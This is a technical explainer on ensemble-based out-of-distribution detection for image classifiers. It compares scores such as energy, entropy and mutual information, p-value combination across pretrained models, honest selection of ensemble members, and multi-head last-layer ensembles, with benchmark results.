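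Averaging the members' logits and then computing the energy gives a different score from averaging their energies. Suppose two members have logits of (10, 0) and (0, 10). Each has an energy of about −10, so the average energy is also about −10, the same as if both members had chosen the same class. The averaged logits are (5, 5), with an energy of about −5.7, which makes the input look much more like out-of-distribution data. Averaging logits therefore penalizes disagreement between members, much as ensemble entropy does, while averaging energies does not. In papers, "ensemble energy" may refer to either score.

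### Averaging features

Some scores need features instead of logits. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* averages the features or logits, whichever the score uses, and then computes the score once. It tests this on DenseNet-121 networks trained on ImageNet-1K. One of the scores, RankFeat, removes the dominant rank-one component of the feature matrix before scoring. The table shows the published results averaged over four OOD datasets.

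| Score | FPR95, one network | FPR95, four networks | AUROC, one network | AUROC, four networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 67.0% | 63.9% | 82.1% | 83.7% |
| Energy | 56.2% | 50.7% | 86.6% | 89.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 78.4% | 71.8% | 67.6% | 76.2% |
| RankFeat | 55.4% | 37.7% | 85.8% | 91.3% |

The two feature-based scores gained the most. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* attributes this to features containing richer and more varied information than logits. On iNaturalist photographs, RankFeat's FPR95 ranged from 46.58% to 84.70% across five single networks, compared with 52.86% to 60.92% for energy. Scores that vary this much between networks are probably less correlated, which may also explain the larger gains, since the variance formula implies that averaging removes more variance when correlation is lower.

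Even so, the gains were uneven. With the Mahalanobis score on scene photographs from Places, using four networks instead of one raised AUROC from 71.57% to 74.44% but also slightly raised FPR95, from 83.89% to 84.14%.

Feature averaging is also awkward because separately trained networks don't arrange their features in the same order. The seventh feature of one network has no particular relation to the seventh of another. Averaging the features creates a new feature space, so a detector that uses class means, covariances or stored neighbours has to recompute them in that space. Averaging the distances computed for each member avoids this problem but requires keeping separate statistics for every member.

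### Disagreement as a score

The usual argument for MI as a detection score is that training makes the members agree on familiar inputs but does not constrain them elsewhere, so disagreement should indicate an unfamiliar input.

The table shows three example inputs to an ensemble with two members and two classes. Entropies are in nats (natural logarithms).

| Members' probabilities | Ensemble entropy | Average entropy | MI |
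|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

Only the first input looks familiar. Ensemble entropy is the same for the other two, but MI is about 0.37 nats for the third and zero for the second, the same as for the first. A detector that relies on MI therefore accepts an input on which every member is equally unsure.

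High average entropy also limits how much members can disagree. Ensemble entropy can't exceed log K for K classes, so MI is at most log K minus the average entropy. Members can disagree strongly only if they favour different answers with some confidence.

### The 2022 test on ImageNet-200

Earlier demonstrations that disagreement reveals unfamiliar inputs mostly used low-dimensional toy data. Xia and Bouganis tested the idea on ordinary photographs. They trained five ResNet-50 networks for 90 epochs on ImageNet-200, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes, changing only the random seed. The individual networks misclassified 19.01% of ID test images on average, and the ensemble misclassified 16.28%.

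Five of the nine OOD datasets contain everyday objects, plants and animals, or textures: Near-ImageNet-200, Caltech-45, OpenImage-O, iNaturalist and Textures. Two are medical, with microscope images of colorectal cancer and frames from colonoscopy videos. One consists of random noise. The last, ImageNet-O, contains images that its creators selected because a trained ResNet classified them confidently.

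| Score, averaged over nine datasets | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, maximum softmax probability | 66.55% | 84.47% |
| Single network, entropy | 62.12% | 85.98% |
| Single network, energy | 47.71% | 88.56% |
| Ensemble, maximum softmax probability | 63.53% | 86.67% |
| Ensemble entropy | 57.97% | 88.21% |
| Average entropy | 57.48% | 88.07% |
| MI | 78.84% | 83.46% |
| Average energy | 43.38% | 90.16% |

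Ensembling lowered FPR95 by about four points for both entropy and energy, but a single network scored by energy beat the ensemble scored by either entropy score. MI was worse than every single-network score. Its worst reported result on photographs was on iNaturalist, where it missed 90.05% of OOD inputs, compared with 59.22% for a single network's entropy.

Most of the OOD images had high average entropy, which limits how much the members can disagree, so their MI was low. Among images with the same average entropy, MI was distributed similarly for ID and OOD inputs, so it added little information. It also varied much less than average entropy, partly because the MI of five members cannot exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats, while the entropy of a prediction over 200 classes can reach 5.30 nats. Ensemble entropy is therefore mostly average entropy, and the two scores performed almost equally overall,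 though they differed more on individual datasets. On iNaturalist, average entropy had an FPR95 of 52.31%, compared with 57.19% for ensemble entropy. On Textures, where MI was slightly higher for OOD images, ensemble entropy did better.

The gains from averaging energies match the variance formula's prediction for highly correlated members. On iNaturalist, averaging lowered FPR95 from 46.18% to 40.14% and raised AUROC from 90.78% to 92.43%. Under the equal-spread Gaussian model, both changes correspond to a correlation of about 0.8 between the members' energies. This correlation is inferred from the gains rather than measured, but if it is roughly right, more networks of the same kind would have added little.

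On random noise, the ensemble did not improve FPR95. Ensemble entropy missed 65.79% of the noise images, compared with 64.78% for a single network's entropy, but the single networks varied so widely on noise that this difference means little. The ensemble did raise AUROC, from 83.61% to 86.95%.

The ranking reversed on ImageNet-O, where MI did best. Xia and Bouganis suggest that individual members were more confident on these images, and so more able to disagree, because the images were selected for confident predictions. That selection also removes the high entropy that the other scores depend on. Xia and Bouganis point to a similar result in machine translation, where models sometimes confidently copy an unfamiliar sentence instead of translating it. Measures of disagreement detected this copying.

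### When disagreement is useful

Disagreement has a clear advantage on ImageNet-O and when the familiar data are themselves ambiguous. Average entropy is a poor guide in both situations. The entropy of the averaged prediction is high for ambiguous inputs as well as unfamiliar ones, so it can be a misleading OOD score (*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, 2026). *Logit Disagreement* (Raina, 2025) gives the example of a dataset in which half the handwritten digits are ordinary and half could pass for more than one digit. The entropy of a standard network could not separate this dataset from pictures of clothing. If all members give an ambiguous digit the same split between 4 and 9, its MI is zero, and a detector based on MI correctly accepts it.

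On cleaner data, Raina's own results agree with those from 2022. Raina used Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution over weights instead of a single set, and drew 500 members from each distribution. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, FPR95 averaged over four OOD datasets was 36.6% for ensemble entropy and 43.2% for MI. (Raina treats OOD as positive and reports a false-negative rate, but it measures the same quantity as FPR95 with ID as positive.)

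Raina then measured disagreement in the logits instead of the probabilities. The method divides each member's logit for the ensemble's predicted class by the sum of these logits over all members to get a weight wₘ, then computes 1/Σₘwₘ². The result equals M when the logits are equal and falls toward 1 when one member's logit dominates. Suppose two members give the predicted class logits of 20 and 10, and give the nine other classes logits of zero. Both probabilities exceed 0.999, so MI is nearly zero, but the logit score is 1.8, compared with 2 for equal logits.

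Logit disagreement had an average FPR95 of 30.0% on the CIFAR-10 tests, and a lower FPR95 than entropy on all four datasets. Average AUROC was almost equal, at 94.2% for logit disagreement and 94.1% for entropy. With handwritten digits as the ID data, entropy had the lower FPR95 on three of four datasets.

There are two reasons for caution. First, in the CIFAR-10 experiments, Raina multiplied the standard deviations of the last layer's weights by 100 at test time to increase the variation between members, and separately trained networks have no such setting. Second, the score depends on relative differences, so a gap of 2 between logits counts more when the logits are near 5 than near 20. Part of the signal may therefore come from unfamiliar inputs having smaller logits, which energy already captures.

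*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that MI works best for OOD detection, but it compares MI only with two other measures of disagreement. The first is the average squared difference between each member's probabilities and the ensemble's. The second uses the members' top classes and is zero whenever they all match. With five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as OOD inputs, AUROC was 87.2% for MI, 86.8% for the squared difference and 77.6% for the top-class measure.

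The last measure does poorly because it ignores differences in confidence when members choose the same class. For example, it is zero for members that give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), while MI is 0.06 nats. Hofman and colleagues did not include total entropy or energy in these OOD tests, so their results support MI over other measures of disagreement but do not show whether disagreement is the best signal. They also warn that the ranking may depend on the type of shift.

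Disagreement does increase on unfamiliar inputs in some newer models. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small pretrained vision network on CIFAR-100. The ensemble's members share the directions encoded in the pretrained weights and differ mainly in how strongly they scale each one. MI was 3.4 times as high on CIFAR-10 images as on CIFAR-100 images for this ensemble, and 3.2 times as high for a deep ensemble. This ratio doesn't determine FPR95 or AUROC, because two distributions with very different averages can still overlap heavily in the tail. Turkoglu and colleagues used maximum softmax probability for their main detection results.

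How a detector measures disagreement also matters. In *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026) trained networks with several last-layer heads on house numbers and used CIFAR-10 as OOD data. They compared MI with the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs of heads and with their own score, which combines confidence and disagreement. Their score is 1 − (1 − e⁻ᴿ)p̄₁, where p̄₁ is the highest average probability and R is the gap between the two highest average probabilities divided by the sum of those classes' standard deviations across heads. For both unfamiliar inputs in the worked table, the gap is zero and the score is 1, its maximum, so it flags the input that MI misses.

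With five heads, this score had an AUROC of 94.1% and an FPR95 of 17.3%. MI had a similar AUROC, within the variation between runs, but the pairwise divergence had an FPR95 of 25.6%. The pairwise measure has no upper limit and is very sensitive to unlikely classes. Suppose two heads both give 98% to the same class, but one gives a third class 1% and the other gives it one in 100 million. The pairwise divergence is about 0.07 nats, while MI is 0.004. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that a score that uses only the top two classes will miss a shift that shows up mainly in the others.

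Li and colleagues raise the more general problem that disagreement reflects uncertainty about which weights are right, and in Bayesian theory that uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate. With enough data, the members would agree even on OOD inputs, although those inputs are as different from the training classes as before. Real networks may not reach this limit, because many sets of weights can fit the same training data and still give different predictions on other inputs. But the argument suggests that a disagreement score chosen on a small training set should be tested again after the set grows.

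All the scores computed from probabilities or logits use the same forward passes, so comparing them requires little more than saving each member's logits. Average energy is a sensible default for ordinary photographs, and ensemble entropy and MI are alternatives to test on OOD images reserved for tuning. Those images should include some that the members classify confidently. Without them, MI is unlikely to show any advantage unless the familiar data are ambiguous.

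## Choosing whole models that make different errors

Averaging removes more error when the members' scores are only weakly correlated. An ensemble builder can get complete networks like this by training one design again from new random starts, training it with different objectives, or picking from existing models. Using existing models avoids training new ones, but they may differ in architecture and image size, which makes their scores harder to combine.

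### New random starts

*Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports results for five DenseNet-121 networks that differ only in their random seeds. Their accuracies on ImageNet-1K lie between 74.25% and 74.46%, so accuracy is no help in choosing between them. Their FPR95, averaged over four OOD datasets, varies far more, from 43.1% to 70.2% with RankFeat as the score and from 54.2% to 57.6% with energy.

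The seed can even change which score looks better in an experiment with a single network. On iNaturalist photographs, RankFeat's FPR95 was 31 points higher than energy's on one network and 14 points lower on another.

Most of the benefit of ensembling comes from the second network. With the energy score, adding a second, third and fourth network lowers average FPR95 by 3.5, 1.4 and 0.7 points. These drops are close to the 6:2:1 ratio that the variance formula predicts for reductions in variance, whatever the correlation. A fifth network would probably lower FPR95 by less than half a point.

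Larger ensembles also give steadier results. For RankFeat on iNaturalist, the standard deviation of FPR95 fell from 14.0 points for single networks to 5.4 for ensembles of four. This drop overstates the improvement, because the ensembles share most of their members.

The members need separate training runs. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, averaging copies of one trained network, each with small random changes to its weights, helped less than averaging separately trained networks. Varying the architecture as well made little difference. With the energy score, a DenseNet-121 paired with a ResNet-50 had an average FPR95 of 52.1%, and the same DenseNet paired with another DenseNet had 52.2%.

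Zhang and colleagues include no deep ensemble in the main results of OpenOOD v1.5, so those results contain no standard benchmark figures to compare with these. The MDSEns entry, despite its name, combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of a single network. Its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 60.43%, compared with 84.20% for the ordinary Mahalanobis score.

### Measuring how similar two networks are

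Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble*, argue that new random starts change too little. Their Self-Coupling Index tests whether two networks have the same features apart from a simple transformation:

1. Take a small random sample of training images and fit a linear map, plus an offset, that turns network B's features into network A's.
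2. Apply the map to B's features for all the test images.
3. Match the results to A's features by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move one set of points onto another.
4. Measure how much of the matching pairs each image with itself.

An index near 1 means the features are nearly interchangeable, and an index near 0 means they are very different. For pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, the index was 0.83 to 0.88 when both had the same training objective and 0.09 to 0.21 when the objectives differed. Training on different 80% subsets of the data barely changed the index.

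Xu and colleagues also measured the loss barrier between networks. They reordered one network's units to match the other's, then measured how far the loss rose above the average of the two networks' losses along a straight line between their weights. The barrier was 0.10 to 0.16 for networks with the same objective and 2.1 to 2.4 for networks with different objectives. A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3, so somewhere between two networks with different objectives the classifier is about as bad as guessing.

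Neither measure shows directly whether two detectors make the same errors. If a linear map aligned two networks' features exactly, their Mahalanobis distances would be identical, because the class means and covariance matrix would change with the features. Yet *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports a standard deviation of 19.9 points in FPR95 on Textures for ensembles that used this score, each made of three ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. The Mahalanobis score gives the most weight to directions in which the features of in-distribution inputs hardly vary, and two networks can differ in those directions and still have a high Self-Coupling Index.

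Comparing the detectors' outputs is more direct. The correlation between two models' scores on held-out ID inputs is the ρ in the variance formula. On validation outliers, one can count the inputs that both models miss. If each model misses 30% of the outliers and their errors are independent, about 9% will be missed by both. If 27% are missed by both, the second model adds almost nothing.

### Different training objectives

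Xu and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 networks on all of CIFAR-10, each with a different objective so that their features would differ. Cross-entropy, the usual objective for classifiers, rewards a high probability for the correct label. Supervised contrastive loss pulls together the features of images in the same class and pushes away those of images in other classes. SimCLR uses no labels and pulls together the features of two altered copies of the same image. The ensemble averages the three networks' features and scores the result by nearest-neighbour distance.

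The table gives averages over five OOD datasets, followed by the separate near-OOD test on CIFAR-100.

| Members | FPR95 | AUROC | FPR95 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cross-entropy | 30.77% | 94.15% | 56.76% |
| Three cross-entropy | 27.78% | 94.56% | 53.41% |
| One SimCLR | 37.27% | 92.32% | 62.38% |
| Three SimCLR | 39.04% | 90.64% | 68.53% |
| One supervised contrastive | 11.07% | 97.93% | 37.42% |
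| Three supervised contrastive | 9.34% | 98.07% | 36.72% |
| One of each | 5.58% | 98.73% | 23.35% |

Three of the averages above differ from those printed by Xu and colleagues, who give an FPR95 of 29.27% and an AUROC of 94.62% for one SimCLR network, and an FPR95 of 10.34% for three supervised contrastive networks. The figures above are the averages of their results for the individual datasets. On these figures, average FPR95 was about 2 points higher with three SimCLR networks than with one, compared with nearly 10 points on the printed averages. Using three SimCLR networks instead of one lowered FPR95 on iSUN and Textures but raised it from 29.68% to 43.99% on LSUN.

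Replacing one cross-entropy network with the mixed ensemble lowers FPR95 by 25.2 points. One member of that ensemble, a supervised contrastive network, lowers it by 19.7 points on its own, nearly four-fifths of the gain. The pairs that Xu and colleagues tested help isolate the effect of mixing.

| Pair | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Two supervised contrastive | 12.34% | 97.09% |
| Supervised contrastive and cross-entropy | 9.37% | 97.95% |
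| Supervised contrastive and SimCLR | 9.42% | 97.81% |
| Cross-entropy and SimCLR | 24.98% | 95.31% |

Replacing one of two supervised contrastive networks with a much weaker one lowered FPR95 by about 3 points. The pair with no supervised contrastive member did better than either of its members alone and than three cross-entropy networks. In three-member ensembles, using a mix of training objectives instead of only supervised contrastive loss lowered FPR95 by 3.8 points.

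Gains of 3 or 4 points need repeated training runs to confirm, but Xu and colleagues report no spread for these results. They also took some of the single-network figures from Sun and colleagues, so comparing one network with three may partly reflect differences in training, which can have a large effect. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, three cross-entropy ResNet-18s with a nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 43.7% on the same five datasets, 16 points higher than in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

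The evidence for mixing is stronger on CIFAR-100, where the mixed ensemble's FPR95 was 13.4 points lower than that of three supervised contrastive networks. On ImageNet-1K, with ResNet-50 networks, the difference was 5 points (30.69% compared with 35.67%), though the mixed ensemble did worse on SUN, a set of scene photographs and one of the four OOD datasets (42.97% compared with 38.69%).

### Combining existing models through p-values

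Models from an existing collection may have features of different sizes, which a detector can't average, and scores on different scales. *Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2022) puts the scores on a common scale by converting each one to a p-value, the share of ID reference inputs that the same model gives an equal or lower score. Higher scores mean more familiar inputs, so a p-value of 2% means that only 2% of the reference inputs are at least as unfamiliar by that model's score.

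The simplest way to combine the models would be to flag an input whenever any model's p-value is 5% or less, but each model adds its own false alarms. Seven independent models would together wrongly flag 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, of ID inputs. Lowering each model's p-value threshold to about 0.7% would bring the combined rate back to 5%, but each model would then miss many OOD inputs.

Xue and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a method from multiple hypothesis testing, with m models and an acceptable false-alarm rate α:

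1. Compute the m p-values for the input and sort them from lowest to highest.
2. Compare the lowest with α/m, the second-lowest with 2α/m, and so on up to α.
3. Flag the input as OOD if at least one p-value is at or below its limit.

With five models and α = 5%, the limits are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%.

| Sorted p-values | Decision |
|---|---|
| 0.4%, 30%, 41%, 62%, 70% | OOD: the lowest is below 1% |
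| 1.8%, 2.5%, 2.8%, 20%, 50% | OOD: the third-lowest is below 3% |
| 3.5%, 22%, 35%, 60%, 81% | ID: none is within its limit |

One model can therefore flag an input alone if its evidence is strong, and several models can do so together on weaker evidence.

If the models' scores are independent, the detector accepts at least a share 1 − α of ID inputs. Under each model, an ID input's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With two models, the detector accepts the input if both p-values exceed α/2, unless both are at most α. The probability of acceptance is therefore (1 − α/2)² − (α/2)² = 1 − α. It is also 1 − α if the two models always give identical p-values, since the detector then flags the input exactly when that shared value is at most α.

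Real models fall between these extremes. When scores are positively correlated, the procedure usually flags fewer ID inputs than the limit α permits. On ImageNet-1K, Xue and colleagues set α to 6.5% to bring the acceptance rate close to 95%, and the detector flagged 5.1% of ID inputs. On CIFAR-10, the acceptance rate with nearest-neighbour scores was 94.96%.

The detector needs enough reference inputs for a p-value to get as low as the smallest limit. With seven models and α = 5%, that limit is 1 in 140. If the input itself is counted among the references, as is usual for small samples, a p-value can only be that low with at least 139 held-out ID inputs. The detector also has to store every model's reference scores, whereas a single-model detector stores one threshold.

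### What a varied collection gained

For CIFAR-10, Xue and colleagues combined six networks trained with cross-entropy and one trained with a contrastive loss. With nearest-neighbour scores, the contrastive network had an average FPR95 of 11.03%, and the other six ranged from 19.98% to 29.17%. Combining all seven lowered the average FPR95 to 3.83% and raised AUROC from 97.93% for the best member to 99.12%. On CIFAR-100 images, FPR95 fell from 38.83% for the best member to 18.29% for the ensemble. Some images from Places365 were flagged by only one of the seven models.

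The ImageNet-1K collection of five models had an average FPR95 of 28.10%, compared with 36.47% for its best member. Nearly all of this improvement came from Textures, where the collection missed 4.57% of OOD inputs and that member missed 38.37%. On Places, the collection was slightly worse than its best member.

In a later version of the work, *Enhancing the Power of OOD Detection via Sample-Aware Model Selection*, Xue, He and colleagues (2024) added DINOv2, a large network trained without labels. The table compares the six-model collection with three of its members.

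| FPR95 | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, contrastive | 30.52% | 48.70% | 58.78% | 15.46% | 38.37% |
| Swin V2-B384 | 5.65% | 49.66% | 52.03% | 38.39% | 36.43% |
| DINOv2 | 3.84% | 29.84% | 38.47% | 35.74% | 26.97% |
| All six models | 2.27% | 41.74% | 49.37% | 3.17% | 24.14% |

The collection has the best average, but DINOv2 alone is 11 to 12 points better on both scene datasets. Adding models lowers the threshold that a single p-value must fall below, so the collection can miss an input that a strong model would correctly flag on its own if the other models' p-values aren't low. Someone who mainly expects unfamiliar scenes would do better with DINOv2 alone.

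Xue and colleagues also compared their procedure with three other ways of combining the same six models: flagging an input if at least 60% of the models do, averaging the p-values, and using the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, a stricter version of their procedure that allows for any correlation between models.

| Combination | ID inputs accepted | OOD inputs accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if any model does | 85.76% | 10.42% | 94.46% |
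| Flag if 60% of models do | 95.41% | 29.84% | 93.98% |
| Average p-value | 98.06% | 44.42% | 93.91% |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 98.23% | 42.21% | 94.24% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 94.71% | 24.14% | 94.59% |

The large differences in how many OOD inputs the detectors accept are misleading, because the detectors also accept different shares of ID inputs. For example, the average of several p-values falls below 5% much less often than a single p-value does, so it needs its own threshold. The detectors' AUROCs differ by less than 0.7 points.

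The results on individual datasets are more useful for comparing the two methods. On Textures, where one member was much stronger than the rest, Benjamini–Hochberg had an AUROC of 99.12%, compared with 94.17% for averaging the p-values. On SUN and Places, averaging the p-values was better by more than a percentage point.

Averaging also seems preferable for networks that differ only in their random starts. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares averaging with combining p-values on the same four DenseNets. With the energy score, averaging the logits gave an FPR95 of 50.59%. Combining p-values gave 56.79%, slightly worse than the 56.0% average of the individual networks. But the AUROCs were almost equal, at 89.01% and 88.65%. The p-value detector may have accepted more than 95% of ID inputs, which is likely if the networks' scores are correlated, and this would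 explain part of the gap in FPR95.

### Selecting members without the test outliers

A large collection makes it easy to choose members by their test results. *Supplementary Material for Enhancing the Power of OOD Detection* (2024) describes a CIFAR-10 collection of more than 20 models, from which Xue and colleagues handpicked the seven above for their superior performance. It mentions no separate outliers for making this choice. Seven models can be chosen from 20 in 77,520 ways, so some sets will look good partly by chance. The handpicked set's FPR95 of 3.83% may therefore be lower than seven models chosen in advance would achieve, although the full collection had a lower FPR95 of 1.62%. For most of the ImageNet-1K models, Xue and colleagues also chose the number of neighbours that minimized the false-positive rate, again without mentioning validation outliers.

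The table shows how much the choice among the five DenseNets can affect FPR95. It gives the average over the four OOD datasets for different ways of picking one network, calculated from the published results for each network.

| Choice of network | RankFeat | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all five, with no choice | 55.4% | 56.2% |
| Best on the other three OOD datasets | 48.7% | 54.2% |
| Best on the test dataset itself | 38.6% | 54.0% |
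| Ensemble of four, with no choice by results | 37.7% | 50.7% |

With RankFeat, a single network looks 10 points better when it is chosen by its results on the test dataset than when it is chosen by its results on other outliers. It then looks nearly as good as an ensemble of four. With energy, it looks only 0.2 points better, because the networks differ less and the same one is best on most datasets. The same problem arises when choosing members for an ensemble, where there are many more combinations to try.

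An honest selection needs ID inputs that no candidate trained on and outliers that play no part in the final test. The tuning data that Zhang and colleagues set aside for CIFAR-10 consist of 1,000 ID images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes. The selection can then proceed as follows:

1. Remove candidates whose ID accuracy is too low for the classification task.
2. Choose the score, its settings and the method of combining members on the validation data.
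3. Start with the candidate that has the lowest validation FPR95, and check that its AUROC is also good.
4. Try adding each remaining candidate, reset the threshold each time, and keep the one that lowers the ensemble's FPR95 the most.
5. Repeat until the gain is within the sampling error or too small to justify running another model.
6. Set the final threshold on fresh ID inputs, run the test once, and report how many candidates were considered.

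The validation outliers should come from several sources, because they affect which model this procedure starts from. It would start from the contrastive ResNet-50 in the ImageNet-1K collection if the outliers were all textures, and from DINOv2 if they were all scenes. If the networks differ only in their seeds, averaging all of them is simpler.

If no validation outliers are available, Xu and colleagues offer a criterion that can work with ID data alone. It selects the members that minimize their average classification loss plus λ times their average pairwise Self-Coupling Index, where λ sets how much diversity counts relative to accuracy. But ID data alone isn't enough to determine which λ gives the best detector, and a low index doesn't guarantee that the members will miss different outliers.

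## Putting several prediction heads on one shared network

A last-layer ensemble computes one set of features for each input and passes it to K small heads, whereas an ensemble of five complete networks computes five sets. Sharing the features saves most of the computation, but it also removes the main source of different errors, because whole networks make different errors mainly when each learns its own features.

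The backbone runs once per input and produces a feature vector h. Each head k computes logits from h (Wₖh + bₖ if the head is a single linear layer), and a softmax turns them into probabilities pₖ. The detector computes a score from the heads' average prediction p̄, their disagreement, or both.

These heads are unrelated to the attention heads inside a Transformer. Often the builder trains the backbone with one head, discards that head, freezes the backbone and trains K new heads on it. In the spiking networks of Anumasa and colleagues, a backbone has about 12.5 million parameters and a head about 0.1 million, so five heads increase the parameter count by about 4%.

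### Why the heads become the same function

The convergence of heads to nearly the same function, or diversity collapse, is easiest to follow for linear heads on a frozen backbone:

1. Every head receives the same features hᵢ and labels yᵢ, and minimizes the same cross-entropy loss.
2. That loss is a convex function of the head's weights. It has no separate valleys for different starting points to lead to, so with small gradient steps the distance between two heads' weights never grows.
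3. The gradient for a head is (1/N) Σᵢ (p(hᵢ) − yᵢ)hᵢᵀ, with each label written as a vector of zeros and a single one. This is a combination of the training feature vectors. If part of a head's starting weights is perpendicular to all of them, training never changes that part, and the heads can keep a difference there.
4. This difference affects only inputs whose features point in a direction that no training input used. With 50,000 training images and 512 features, there is usually no such direction. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, would erase the difference anyway.

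Giving each head its own order of training examples doesn't help much, because the order doesn't change the minimum of the loss. Heads with a hidden layer have a non-convex loss and more freedom to differ, but Anumasa and colleagues argue that they still learn similar functions because they share the same features, labels and objective.

Gillis and Spadon measured the effect by training 32 linear heads on each of two frozen CIFAR-10 backbones. Random starting weights with this many dimensions are almost perpendicular, but after training the average absolute cosine similarity between two heads' weights was 0.96. They attribute this collapse to the gradients that heads share through the backbone. A frozen backbone receives no gradients, so convexity seems a better explanation for these experiments. Shared gradients may still contribute when the backbone and heads train together.

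### Different weights can give the same predictions

An obvious remedy is to push the heads' weights apart. Gillis and Spadon write each head's weights as one long vector, scale it to length one to get ŵₖ, and add this penalty to the loss:

Ω(W) = [1 / K(K − 1)] Σᵢ≠ⱼ (ŵᵢ · ŵⱼ)².

It is zero when all the weight vectors are perpendicular. It lowered the average cosine similarity from 0.96 to 0.03 or less on the two backbones above. Detection changed much less. With mutual information (MI) as the score, AUROC on unfamiliar CIFAR-10 classes rose from 64.6% to 65.6% on the weaker backbone and from 74.6% to 77.1% on the stronger one.

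Heads can satisfy the penalty without changing any prediction. Adding the same vector a to the weights of every class in a head adds a · h to every logit, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Giving each head its own large a, perpendicular to those of the other heads, therefore makes the heads' weights nearly perpendicular without changing their probabilities.

The penalty is weaker still if each head has two layers and the penalty applies to the lower one. For example, one head's lower layer might pass on two features unchanged while another's swaps them. Their weights, written as vectors, are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which are perpendicular. But the second head's upper layer can swap the features back, so that both heads compute the same function.

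### Heads that specialize

A second approach changes the objective so that the heads no longer all learn the same thing. In the usual version, the training procedure finds the head with the lowest loss on each example and gives that head most of the weight:

L = Σₖ wₖLₖ, where wₖ = 1 − ε for the best head and ε / (K − 1) for each of the others.

A head that starts slightly better on one kind of image gets most of the gradient from such images and improves on them further. Setting ε to (K − 1)/K gives every head equal weight, as in ordinary training.

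In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology Using Multi-Head Convolutional Neural Networks*, Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens (2020) use a "meta-loss" that distributes gradients among the heads so that they specialize, and call the resulting networks M-heads. They trained these networks to distinguish normal lymph node tissue from breast cancer metastases, then tested them on lymph nodes with lymphoma, a different cancer. The table gives their results, with reported ranges in brackets. Monte Carlo dropout creates ensemble members by randomly switching off units in one network.

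| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 45.2% (25.1–65.4) | 84.2% (77.5–91.3) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 48.3% (26.9–68.2) | 88.3% (81.5–94.1) |
| Ten complete networks | 43.4% (24.0–62.5) | 86.8% (79.9–92.9) |
| Ten specialized heads | 28.9% (12.0–46.2) | 91.7% (86.3–96.5) |

The heads have the best averages, but the ranges are wide. The heads' FPR95 range spans 34 points and includes the averages of both the single network and the ten complete networks. Overlapping ranges don't rule out a real difference, because all four detectors were tested on the same tissue, and the same tissue slides may have been hard for all of them. A slide-by-slide comparison would be more informative. The presentation slides in which Linmans and colleagues report these FPR95 figures don't state whether the positive class is ID or OOD, so it is unsafe to compare the figures with those from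 other work.

They also report that the meta-loss improved AUROC, which separates the effect of specializing from the effect of having more heads. *Uncertainty estimation of weakly supervised predictive models for out-of-distribution detection*, a thesis from the University of British Columbia, also reports that a meta-loss improved both FPR95 and AUROC in digital pathology. Specialized heads can disagree on familiar inputs too, because each head has learned less about the examples that other heads won.

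### Agreeing on sharp images and disagreeing on blurred ones

Anumasa and colleagues ask for disagreement only where the image is degraded. Their backbone stays frozen, and each training step updates five heads as follows:

1. Select each image in the batch for blurring with probability 0.3. Average its pixels over a square window 5, 7, 9 or 11 pixels wide. The whole image is 64 pixels wide.
2. On the sharp images, compute every head's cross-entropy loss in the usual way.
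3. On the blurred images, ignore the labels and measure how far the heads' predictions are from their average.
4. Subtract λ times this disagreement from the cross-entropy, with λ = 0.3.

The full loss is

L = L_CE − λD, where D = (1/K) Σₖ KL(pₖ ‖ p̄), averaged over the blurred images.

D is the same quantity as MI, so the loss rewards a high MI on blurred images. With five heads, MI is at most 1.61 nats, which limits the reward to 0.48. The divergence between pairs of heads is unbounded, so a loss that rewarded it could lead to ever more extreme predictions and lower accuracy.

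They chose blur after checking which image changes make separately trained networks disagree. Five complete networks had an average MI of 0.023 nats on clean satellite images, 0.033 after a 90-degree rotation, 0.252 with added noise and 0.288 with strong blur. Blur also preserves the broad layout of the scene, whereas noise can destroy it.

The training images came from EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images in ten land-cover classes. The table shows the results on UCM aerial photographs for the Transformer-based Spikformer and the convolutional ResNet19-SNN. All rows except the last use maximum softmax probability, and in-distribution (ID) images are the positive class.

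| Detector | Spikformer FPR95 | Spikformer AUROC | ResNet19-SNN FPR95 | ResNet19-SNN AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One backbone, one head | 43.71% | 89.53% | 44.32% | 88.96% |
| One backbone, five agree-disagree heads | 23.41% | 94.82% | 39.19% | 89.90% |
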